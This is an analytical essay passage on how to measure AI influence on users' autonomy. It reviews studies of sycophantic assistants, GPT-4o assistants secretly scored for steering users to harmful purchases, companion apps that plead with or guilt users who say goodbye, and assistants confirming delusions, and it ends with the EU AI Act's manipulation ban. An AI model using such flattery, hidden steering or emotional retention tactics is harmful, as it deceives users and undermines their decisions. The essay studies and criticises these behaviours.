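One side of the study's comparison, the sycophantic version, resembled what people got from assistants at the time, even though it had special instructions. Cheng and colleagues had ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply in the participants' conversations, and these replies endorsed the user's actions about as often as the sycophantic version did.

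A developer deciding how an assistant should behave also needs a comparison between two assistants, because many of its users will consult some assistant in any case. Tappin himself points out that the alternatives change as more people use assistants, since the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. But developers are unlikely to release an assistant that condemns every user. A company choosing between a flattering assistant and a balanced one would want to know the difference between those two, which may be much smaller than the difference between a flattering assistant and a condemning one.

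The experiments with imagined conflicts also have a standard for judging participants' answers that doesn't depend on what the assistant replaces. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so a participant who felt more in the right after the flattering reply moved further from the readers' verdict. If that verdict was sound, she judged worse than those who had read the critical reply, whoever she might otherwise have talked to.

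In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply. This made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them. A friend who said the same flattering things might therefore do as much damage as an assistant. This supports the claim that flattery distorts people's judgement, but it also strengthens Tappin's objection. The harm done by switching from friends to assistants then depends on how often friends flatter, which can't be inferred from how often Reddit users do.

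The persuasion experiments involve a similar uncertainty. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have heard none. Tappin adds that few people want to discuss politics with a machine for ten minutes, but many will sit through a 30-second advertisement. An assistant could therefore be more persuasive per conversation than the advertisement it replaced and still change fewer votes.

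### An assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that were secretly working against the user. Their 233 participants played an imaginary person who was either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The researchers gave each scenario four options, one designed to be best for that person and three designed to be harmful in different ways. One tracker, for example, was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually push the total cost over the person's budget.

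Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. Sabour and colleagues gave a third assistant the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, but it led to harmful choices at about the same rate as the manipulative assistant without the list.

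| Decision and assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchases, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Emotional problems, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional problems, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |

These percentages come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful switches in purchases, without explaining the difference.

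The design uses both a temporal and a counterfactual baseline. In purchase decisions, 61.4% of participants switched to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, and 28.3% did so with the neutral one. Someone who looked only at changes during the conversation might attribute the full 61.4% to manipulation, but the counterfactual difference is 33.1 percentage points. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in GPT-4o may have influenced people even when it had no hidden aim. Some participants may also have changed their minds because they were considering the options a second time. A group that reconsidered without an assistant would have helped to separate these explanations.

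### Attitudes, decisions and autonomy

An influence can change someone's attitude, make her decision better or worse, or reduce her autonomy, and it can do any of these without the others. A voter who changes her mind because of an accurate statistic doesn't lose any autonomy. A shopper who lets an assistant pick all her purchases may buy better things but have less autonomy. Someone may also lose autonomy while keeping the same opinion, if he stops checking whether it is true.

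Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and donations. They had no standard for which policy opinions were correct, so their main results don't show whether anyone decided better or worse. Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own conduct and what they intended to do about it. For the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdicts give some indication of whether those judgements were good, but for the live conversations the researchers sought conflicts in which either side could reasonably claim to be right. Sabour and colleagues measured the quality of decisions, by their own standard and for an imaginary user.

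None of the main outcomes in these studies measures autonomy. A switch to a harmful option shows only that someone chose badly, although Sabour and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to autonomy. About as many people switched to the best purchase with the neutral assistant as switched to a harmful one with the manipulative assistant, and the first group may have deferred to their assistant just as uncritically as the second. If so, the first group chose better but was no more autonomous.

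Some secondary results are more relevant. On an endorsement theory, it matters whether people approve of the influence, and mostly they did. Participants in the sycophancy experiments rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use that assistant again. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. But they gave these ratings without knowing the assistant's instructions. Both research teams explained the deception afterwards, and they could have tested informed endorsement fairly easily by then asking participants to rate the assistant and their own decisions again.

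Those who define manipulation as hidden influence can look at how many people noticed it. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants this directly, but some mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the purchase scenarios: 13.2% of those who talked to the manipulative assistant, 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics, and none of those who talked to the neutral assistant. The tactics seem to have made the influence easier to notice without making harmful choices more common.

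The content of the conversations matters for theories that tie autonomy to reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic version mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than a tenth of its replies, while the condemning version mentioned it much more often. This suggests that users of the sycophantic version were shown fewer considerations, but the finding covers only what the assistant wrote, not what users thought about.

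Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. They offer three possible explanations: each claim persuades a little, a longer list is more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two, people are at least responding to what the persuader says, whereas in the third they are using a shortcut that a fluent speaker can exploit with false claims. The data don't show which explanation is right, so they don't show whether the AI's extra persuasiveness reduced people's autonomy.

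Researchers could test this more directly by adapting the notice about yesterday's salad. After the conversation, they could give everyone the same strong reason to reconsider, such as proof that a central claim was false. They could then compare how much people revise their opinions after talking to the AI, to a debater or to nobody. If those who talked to the AI revised less than they should, and less than the others did, the AI probably made them less responsive to that reason.

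### From averages to one person

Suppose Nadia switched to a harmful purchase after talking to the manipulative assistant. Although randomization makes the groups comparable, we can't tell whether she would also have switched after talking to the neutral one, because she had only one of the two conversations.

The percentages do set limits. Out of 100 people, 61.4 switch to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant and 28.3 with the neutral one. At most 28.3 would switch with both, so at least 33.1 switch only with the manipulative one. If *p*₁ is the rate with the manipulative assistant and *p*₀ the rate with the neutral one, and we know nothing else about Nadia, the chance that she would have avoided the harmful option with the neutral assistant is at least

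(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 33.1 / 61.4 ≈ 54%.

It could also be as high as 100%, if the two assistants mislead entirely different people. With the figures in the paper's abstract, the lower limit is only 43%, so whether we can say that the manipulation probably made the difference for her depends on which figures we use. In the emotional scenarios, the lower limit is 70%. All three limits ignore sampling error, which may be large with 233 participants.

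An average change on a scale is even less informative about individuals. The AI's 13-point effect on political opinions could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved 52 points and the rest didn't move. An average effect of zero can also hide individual differences. The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive overall, but some participants might have found one much more persuasive than the other.

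An AI can also cause a person to change her mind even if she would have reached the same view without it. Among people who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to different groups of human persuaders. By the same calculation, the chance that the most successful of those groups would have failed to persuade a particular person whom the AI persuaded could be as low as 29%. If a human would have persuaded her too, this is preemption, as it was with Iris and the pension form.

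Researchers can get closer to individual effects by looking for groups of people who respond in much the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants by age, politics, personality and other traits into 49 overlapping subgroups, and the AI had a statistically significant lead over the human persuaders in 45 of them. That makes it less likely that a few unusual groups account for the overall lead, but each subgroup's result is still an average and doesn't show how the AI affected a particular person. Having one person discuss the same policy with both persuaders wouldn't show this either, because the first conversation might change the person's mind before the second began.

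## AI assistants that shape mood

The assistants in the persuasion experiments worked largely by giving people claims to consider. An assistant can also influence a decision by changing a person's mood, which can affect what they notice, how risky a plan seems and how readily they agree to it. For example, a nervous traveller may be more likely than a cheerful one to read the cancellation terms.

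Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* discusses two views of how feelings enter deliberation. On the milder view, emotions make a person's values more salient. Her anger at an insult to a colleague, for example, may remind her how much she cares about fairness, and an assistant that calmed her down would make that value less prominent when she decided what to do. On the stronger view, a moral judgement is a feeling, and the reasoning that follows only justifies it. An assistant that changed her feeling would therefore change her judgement, and she would supply the reasons for the new judgement herself. Farina concludes that AI systems that can recognise and induce emotions could restrict people's autonomy, but accepts that someone who can't control how strongly she feels may welcome their help.

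### The holiday question after dinner

Enoch imagines a man who wants his partner to agree to a particular holiday. He knows she is more inclined to give way after a good meal, so he asks after a really good dinner, and she agrees. She would probably have refused before dinner. Enoch adds that she will enjoy this holiday more than the ones she might have preferred earlier, so the man isn't acting against her interests. Enoch still thinks the man does not fully respect her autonomy, and he asks anyone who doubts this to imagine a relationship in which nearly every conversation works this way.

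But her mood before dinner isn't neutral either, since hunger can make her refuse just as a good meal can make her agree. Enoch accepts in a note that there is nothing special about discussions before dinner, and that the man doesn't offend against her autonomy by failing to ask when she is least likely to agree. He also considers a partner who is usually too unwilling to compromise and so may reason better after dinner. On Enoch's account, choosing the moment could still reduce her autonomy, because the man's plan might be a salient part of the explanation for her answer.

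One could use her usual mood as the baseline, but for someone who is usually anxious, this makes anxiety the standard and treats relief from it as interference. One could instead ask how she would have answered if the man had raised the subject as soon as he thought of it. This removes the effect of his planning, but her mood would still depend on chance, since he might have thought of it during a traffic jam or a party. A third possible baseline is the mood in which she would choose to make such decisions. If she has told him never to discuss money when she is hungry, he has a good reason to wait, but many people have never considered which mood they decide best in.

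It may be better to ask whether her answer changes with her mood. If she still likes the plan at breakfast, the dinner probably mattered little. If she likes it after every dinner and dislikes it before every one, her mood is deciding her answer both times, and neither answer is obviously the real one. The man can allow for this by waiting to book until they have talked again the next day. An assistant that sells holidays could do the same, but it could also talk to her at any hour, wait until she is in a good mood or try to put her in one.

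### Three assistants

Leila's assistant jokes with her and praises her photographs, then offers her a camera on a payment plan. Omar has been low since he lost his job and can't face a letter from his bank. His assistant talks to him kindly and suggests a walk. He then reads the letter and compares the options in it. Grace had begun to wonder whether to leave a dull job when she started chatting to an assistant every evening. The chats keep her mildly content, and she doesn't give the job much thought for months.

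Suppose their autonomy in these decisions has the following scores, which are invented like the earlier ones.

| User | Before | Without the mood change | With it | Temporal difference | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Omar | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Grace | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

Leila is less careful about the payment plan than she was before the jokes, and less careful than she would have been if the assistant had made the same offer plainly. The temporal and counterfactual baselines agree as long as the alternative is a plain offer. If the assistant would otherwise have offered her nothing, she would have made no decision about a camera, so there would be no counterfactual level of care to compare. If she had arrived too irritable to read anything, the jokes might instead have made her more careful by helping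 her read the terms.

Omar gains on both comparisons, but the temporal one overstates the assistant's effect because he was at a low point and his mood would have improved somewhat by the evening anyway. The time of the comparison also matters. If the bank wanted an answer by noon, that improvement would have come too late, and the assistant deserves credit for more than 0.1.

Grace's score never changes, so comparing her with how she was before shows no loss. But the assistant removed the discontent that would have led her to think harder about leaving. A person can therefore lose autonomy relative to the counterfactual baseline even if her score stays the same. Whether Grace did depends on what she would have done instead of chatting. If she would have spent her evenings drinking in front of the television, leaving her at 0.5, the assistant increased her autonomy by 0.1.

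A moralized baseline suits Leila's case best, because she arguably had a right to know that the compliments were part of a sale. Farina, borrowing from the philosopher Michael Klenk, says that manipulation occurs when an injustice causes mental states that would not otherwise have existed. This definition uses a moralized baseline to identify the injustice and a counterfactual one to identify its effect. Omar has a right to an honest account of his debts, and his assistant can cheer him up without violating that right. It is harder to say what Grace is entitled to. Nobody is obliged to leave her discontented, and a friend who cheered her up every evening would not seem to wrong her. She might have a complaint if the company had designed the assistant to keep her from changing her life, but that complaint would be about the company's aim more than her mood.

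### Does the feeling fit the facts?

In his early account of manipulation, Noggle says that emotions should suit the situation, which suggests a test that needs no baseline. If Grace has good reason to leave her job, her contentment seems to fail this test, and we can say so without guessing how she would otherwise have spent her evenings.

The test is less helpful for Omar. His low mood may suit his circumstances, since he has lost his job and owes money. The kind conversation makes his mood fit the facts less closely, but it lets him think about them. If the assistant had cheered him up by telling him that the debt was small, his relief would not have fitted the facts either, and he would have reasoned worse about the letter. The effect on his autonomy depends on whether the change in mood helps him respond to his situation, and being slightly more cheerful than the facts warrant may help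 him do that better than a low mood that fits them.

Part of the difficulty is that moods often aren't about anything in particular. Fear of a dog fits if the dog is dangerous, but general cheerfulness may not have to match any fact. Leila's amusement fits the jokes, which were funny, but it has no bearing on whether she can afford a camera. We could require that a feeling be a fitting response to the decision itself, but then a couple's pleasure in a good dinner would fail the test whenever they discussed a decision that wasn't about food.

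A fitting feeling can also serve a manipulative purpose. Suppose the assistant correctly reminds Leila that she has hardly any pictures of her daughter's early years, and offers the camera while she is sad about it. Her sadness fits the facts and is relevant to the purchase, but the assistant brought up the lack of pictures and not the size of her overdraft. The test also doesn't show what the assistant changed. If television would have made Grace just as contented, her contentment would have been just as unfitting without the assistant.

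### Fifteen minutes of company

Experiments on mood have the same problem of choosing an alternative. Tappin describes experiments on loneliness, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, that compared OpenAI's GPT models with other ways of passing the time. In one, participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness by roughly the same amount as talking to the stranger. The people who watched YouTube or sat alone showed no such decrease.

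GPT-3 therefore relieved loneliness compared with YouTube or solitude, but little or not at all compared with a stranger. In another experiment, participants reported their loneliness every day for a week. Those assigned to talk to GPT-4 were less lonely on most but not all days than those who weren't. In a third experiment, GPT-4 reduced loneliness compared with writing in a journal.

Tappin criticises parts of the study's design and analysis, and notes that it did not compare chatting with GPT-3 to spending time with friends or family. If an online stranger did as well as GPT-3 in 15 minutes, a close friend might do better. That comparison would matter much more for someone who turned down an invitation in order to chat than for someone who had no invitation.

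Feeling less lonely doesn't necessarily make someone more autonomous, either. It might help someone like Omar deal with his post, or make it easier for someone like Grace not to look for company.

### Several weeks of use

A trial that lasts for weeks can compare participants both with their own condition at the start and with a control group. Tappin describes a four-week randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had fine-tuned for mental health treatment. The participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms of all three improved significantly more among those who used Therabot than in the control group.

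The researchers had put the control group on a waiting list for Therabot. Critics objected that waiting lists may make symptoms worse, and Tappin suggests that knowing one is missing out on treatment is stressful. If so, part of the measured benefit came from the harm of waiting, and Therabot might have looked less effective compared with untreated people who didn't know they were waiting. The trial also had no group with a human therapist, although the university's press release and later media coverage suggested that Therabot's benefits rivalled those of therapy by humans. Still, there aren't enough therapists, and Tappin accepts that for some patients the real alternative may be months of waiting. The control group was about the right comparison for those patients.

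Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games on their own, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed the same loneliness scale four times. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships compared with the games.

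Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants to rate how much their daily task had harmed or helped their social lives, with 4 as neutral, and measured each answer's distance from 4. This captures opposite effects that an average would hide, because answers of 2 and 6 average out to no effect but each counts as an impact of 2. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact, and those who most wanted company tended to see it that way. These associations are weaker evidence about causes than the comparison with word games, because the study did not randomize who wanted company or who found Replika humanlike. They also depend on participants' own estimates of how the task had changed their lives.

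Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing an interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy.

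Participants rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. Those who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive afterwards than those who talked to the colder ones, adjusting for their mood beforehand. This benefit shrank over the month, and by the end the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Someone who measured only the improvement in mood after each chat might have expected a month of chats to improve emotional or social health too.

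People who discussed personal matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores). Kirk and colleagues also followed a separate group who had only one conversation during the month. Compared with that group, people who discussed personal matters were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were better off. So a month of personal conversations looks mildly harmful if the alternative is discussing policy with an AI every weekday, which few people would otherwise be doing, and neutral if the alternative is hardly talking to one. The second comparison is less reliable because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies. And because every group used the AI at least once, the trial can't show how either kind of conversation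 compares with none.

The trial's results on attachment bear more directly on autonomy. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4. Over the same month, they became sadder about parting from the AI. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person would show this pattern. The estimate rises to one more in every 11 when people who had a relationship-seeking version and discussed personal matters are compared with people who had a colder version and discussed policy.

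Wanting something more while enjoying it less recalls Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug because of a craving he hates. But sadness at parting doesn't show whether these people would rather not want the AI. Some may have been glad of their attachment, while others may have wished they could do without it. On an endorsement theory, only the second group would have lost autonomy by giving in.

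Relationship-seeking versions also made people about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for how inclined they were at the start. This is a preference shift, in which using a system at least partly causes a change in what a person wants. A company that surveyed these people after the month would find more demand for companions than before it, and its own product might be the reason.

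Simple before-and-after studies can cover longer periods, but they make causes harder to identify. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. The companions may have crowded out human company, but people whose friendships were already fading may also have kept using the app for that reason. The study did not assign any users to stop, which would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers adjusted for the many people who dropped out, but that does not address this problem.

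### When the user says goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a companion app has just told it that she intends to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps reply. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app, and two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

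The coders found manipulative replies in 59% of the chats on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The average for the other five apps is 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In some, the companion acted out grabbing the user to stop her. These rates apply only when a user says goodbye, which people did between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time in three sets of real conversations with chatbots.

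De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects of such replies by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards (seconds) | Average messages sent afterwards |
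|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The temporal and counterfactual baselines seem to agree here. The user was about to leave a moment earlier, and she would probably have left if the assistant had replied with a friendly goodbye. But the participants in the experiment had not decided to leave. The researchers told them to send one of three farewells, so some may have been happy to stay. A user who says goodbye at home because she has to get up at six gives much better evidence of what she wants.

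Staying longer also doesn't have to mean losing autonomy. A user who stays because the companion reminds her of something she wanted to ask has responded to a reason. The participants mostly stayed for other reasons. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and that anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra messages. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that she was leaving, and in over 40% she was polite. Others told the companion off. A woman who sends three angry messages before closing the app counts as more engaged than one who leaves at once, though she may be defending her autonomy.

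It helps to ask whether the feeling fits the facts. Curiosity about the "one more thing" is fitting if the companion has something worth hearing, but not if the hint is only a way to delay her. Worry about abandoning a companion is fitting only if leaving could hurt it.

The hint was the most effective reply and also among the least resented. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and imagined being the user. They rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Replies in which the assistant grabbed or pleaded with the user made participants more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the hint did not. Complaints and cancellations are therefore a poor guide to which replies keep people longest.

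### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of similar problems in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions.

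The definition of a disempowered person describes her state, but applying the definition of a disempowering conversation requires knowing what the user believed and valued before the conversation, or what she would have believed and valued without it. A transcript seldom shows either, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over what patients believe about their health, which is large but may be used well.

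They used Claude models to rate each conversation. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Such potential was also more common among users who were in distress or emotionally attached to the assistant.

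The definition covers outcomes but not capacities. A user who can no longer write a difficult message by herself isn't disempowered under it if the messages she sends still express her values. The long-run worry that nudges will make people worse at deciding for themselves therefore falls partly outside what Sharma and colleagues set out to measure.

They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their values. Some had sent messages that the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report a regret. Rating errors, however, could make rates too high. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account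 for about two thirds of the reported rate of severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues say that their method isn't suited to precise estimates.

Users who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, as we would expect from self-validation. They were well below average where users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who ask for relationship advice may also give a thumbs-up more often than people who ask for help with code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area.

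Without a comparison group, the analysis can show that certain exchanges occur, roughly how often, and in which areas of life, but not how much difference the assistant made. Suppose a man already believes that his neighbours are spying on him, and the assistant agrees. If he would otherwise have spent the evening on a forum where everyone agreed with him, the assistant may have changed nothing. But if he would have telephoned his sister, the assistant may have kept him from the one person who would have argued with him. In many of the transcripts with potential to distort reality, the user's beliefs became more elaborate as the conversation went on. This is a before-and-after comparison within a single evening, so it can't rule out that the users would have worked themselves up without any help.

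Disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this comparison has a similar limitation. It uses a different set of conversations for each period, and the people in them may have changed. For example, as assistants make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may rate a failed piece of code, so emotional conversations would make up more of the sample.

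Sharma and colleagues ran one controlled comparison, on replies instead of people. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 made-up requests that invited disempowering answers, and used a preference model to pick the best. Preference models score replies and help to train assistants. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model chose from more replies. So on these requests, the preference model didn't favour such answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

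## The counterfactual test in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain AI systems that cause people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". A regulator applying this ban has to form a view about what the user would have done otherwise, but an assistant's transcripts show only what it wrote and what the user did next.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The most detailed official reading of the ban is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission approved in draft on 4 February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly,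 partly because the fines are high.

### Technique, impairment, decision, harm

The ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU, provided that the system meets several further conditions together.

First, the system must use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the other two. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. This is nearly circular, because an authority has to know that a technique undermines autonomy before it can classify the technique as manipulative.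 The Commission's examples are more useful, such as a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, much as the man in Enoch's example waits until after dinner to suggest a holiday.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies even if nobody intended it, since a system can learn to manipulate in training. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "nudging" people into decisions in a way that impairs their autonomy, but it is describing deception, which a salad display doesn't involve.

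Second, the technique must distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The Commission takes this to mean that the technique must substantially reduce their ability to decide in an informed and autonomous way. This condition is the closest thing in the article to a measure of lost autonomy, and a reduction implies a baseline.

Third, the impairment must cause the person to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. This separate test compares decisions instead of abilities. An AI system that got a diner to grab, without thinking, the salad she would have chosen anyway might meet the second condition, but it wouldn't meet the third.

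Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because it is unlikely to harm them significantly. Someone who wanted to decide for herself whether to smoke might still think the chatbot had wronged her, but the article protects her autonomy only where losing it would lead to some other significant harm.

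### One loan, three alternatives

Suppose Petra wants a new kitchen and asks a lender's AI assistant about borrowing €15,000. The assistant falsely tells her that the interest rate will go up at midnight. She signs that evening for a five-year loan at 20%, on which she will pay about €8,800 in interest. The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and it could well have impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Whether it caused her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken depends on the alternative used for comparison.

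| Instead of this assistant | What Petra would have done | Would she have decided differently? | Extra interest she now pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the lender's online form | Put the form off and kept her old kitchen | Yes | €8,800 |
| The same assistant without the false deadline | Taken the same loan | No | None |
| A price-comparison website | Borrowed €15,000 elsewhere at 10% | Yes, if the decision was to take this loan; no, if it was to borrow €15,000 | €4,700 |

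The answers in the table are invented, but they could all be true of the same woman on the same evening. The harm also depends on which alternative the loan is compared with. It costs her €8,800 more than not borrowing, but no more than she would have paid if the assistant had been honest.

The Commission never chooses among these alternatives, and its wording varies between paragraphs. When it discusses manipulative techniques, it asks what people would normally have done without them, which corresponds to the second row. When it discusses deceptive chatbots, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without "the interaction with the AI system or the deceptive AI generated content", which could fit either of the first two rows. When it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, it refers to decisions that people might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at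 play".

A fourth alternative is to imagine that Petra was fully aware of the influence, which can give a different result from imagining an honest assistant. She would have signed if the assistant had never mentioned a deadline, but if she had known that it invented one, she might have refused to do business with a lender that lies to its customers.

The article's wording favours the second row. It requires that the system impair the person's ability to decide and "thereby" cause the decision, so the comparison should remove whatever impaired that ability. Removing the assistant altogether would remove too much. If it had persuaded Petra to borrow by telling her only the truth, she would not have borrowed without it, but the Commission regards such influence as lawful persuasion. The second row also needs to specify what the assistant would have said instead. If it simply hadn't mentioned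 a deadline, Petra might still have been in a hurry, but if it had told her the rate would hold for a month, she might have waited a day before deciding.

The guidelines help least with other sources of information that the user might have relied on instead of the assistant. The Commission excludes distortions and harms caused by outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life that make her depressed. But this exclusion doesn't address what would have happened without the assistant. If the comparison website would have shown Petra the same false deadline, the case is one of preemption, like Tom's pension form, and the guidelines don't explain whether the lender could use that as a defence.

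The lender can still violate the article even if Petra would have signed anyway. The article covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the lender may have added the deadline to make people sign. Even where nobody intended a distortion, the Commission requires only sufficient indication that the system is likely to cause one or capable of doing so, not proof that one has occurred. An authority can therefore ask how the false deadline would tend to affect applicants, but to answer that it needs some idea of a typical applicant.

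### The average consumer

The test of what someone would otherwise have decided comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by businesses. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that such practices are generally unlawful if they cause the "average consumer" to take a transactional decision she would not otherwise have taken. The Commission recommends drawing on the directive to interpret Article 5(1)(a).

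European law defines the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this standard to the Court's preference, since a 1979 judgment, for informing consumers over banning commercial practices. Critics complain that the law came to protect attentive consumers at the expense of weak ones.

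The average-consumer standard replaces Petra's counterfactual with that of an imaginary person. If Petra panicked at a deadline that a reasonably careful applicant would have ignored, the lender changed her decision but did not break the directive's general test, because a practice that distorts only less careful people's behaviour isn't unfair under that test. Conversely, if the deadline would have rushed a typical applicant into signing, the practice is unfair even if Petra had already made up her mind.

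Judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would react to a practice, although the Commission advises them to use behavioural research. The average consumer is not a statistical average, unlike the average effects in the persuasion experiments, so nobody has to prove that the practice swayed a certain percentage of people. If an experiment found that false deadlines raised the share of applicants who signed from 30% to 50%, a judge could treat this as good evidence and still conclude that a reasonably circumspect person would have checked the date.

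*Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post on the Court's case law, argues that judges who apply this standard are really answering a normative question about how much protection consumers should have. If so, the test combines two of the baselines that philosophers keep separate. It is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened without the practice, and partly moralized because it assumes a person who is as careful as consumers ought to be.

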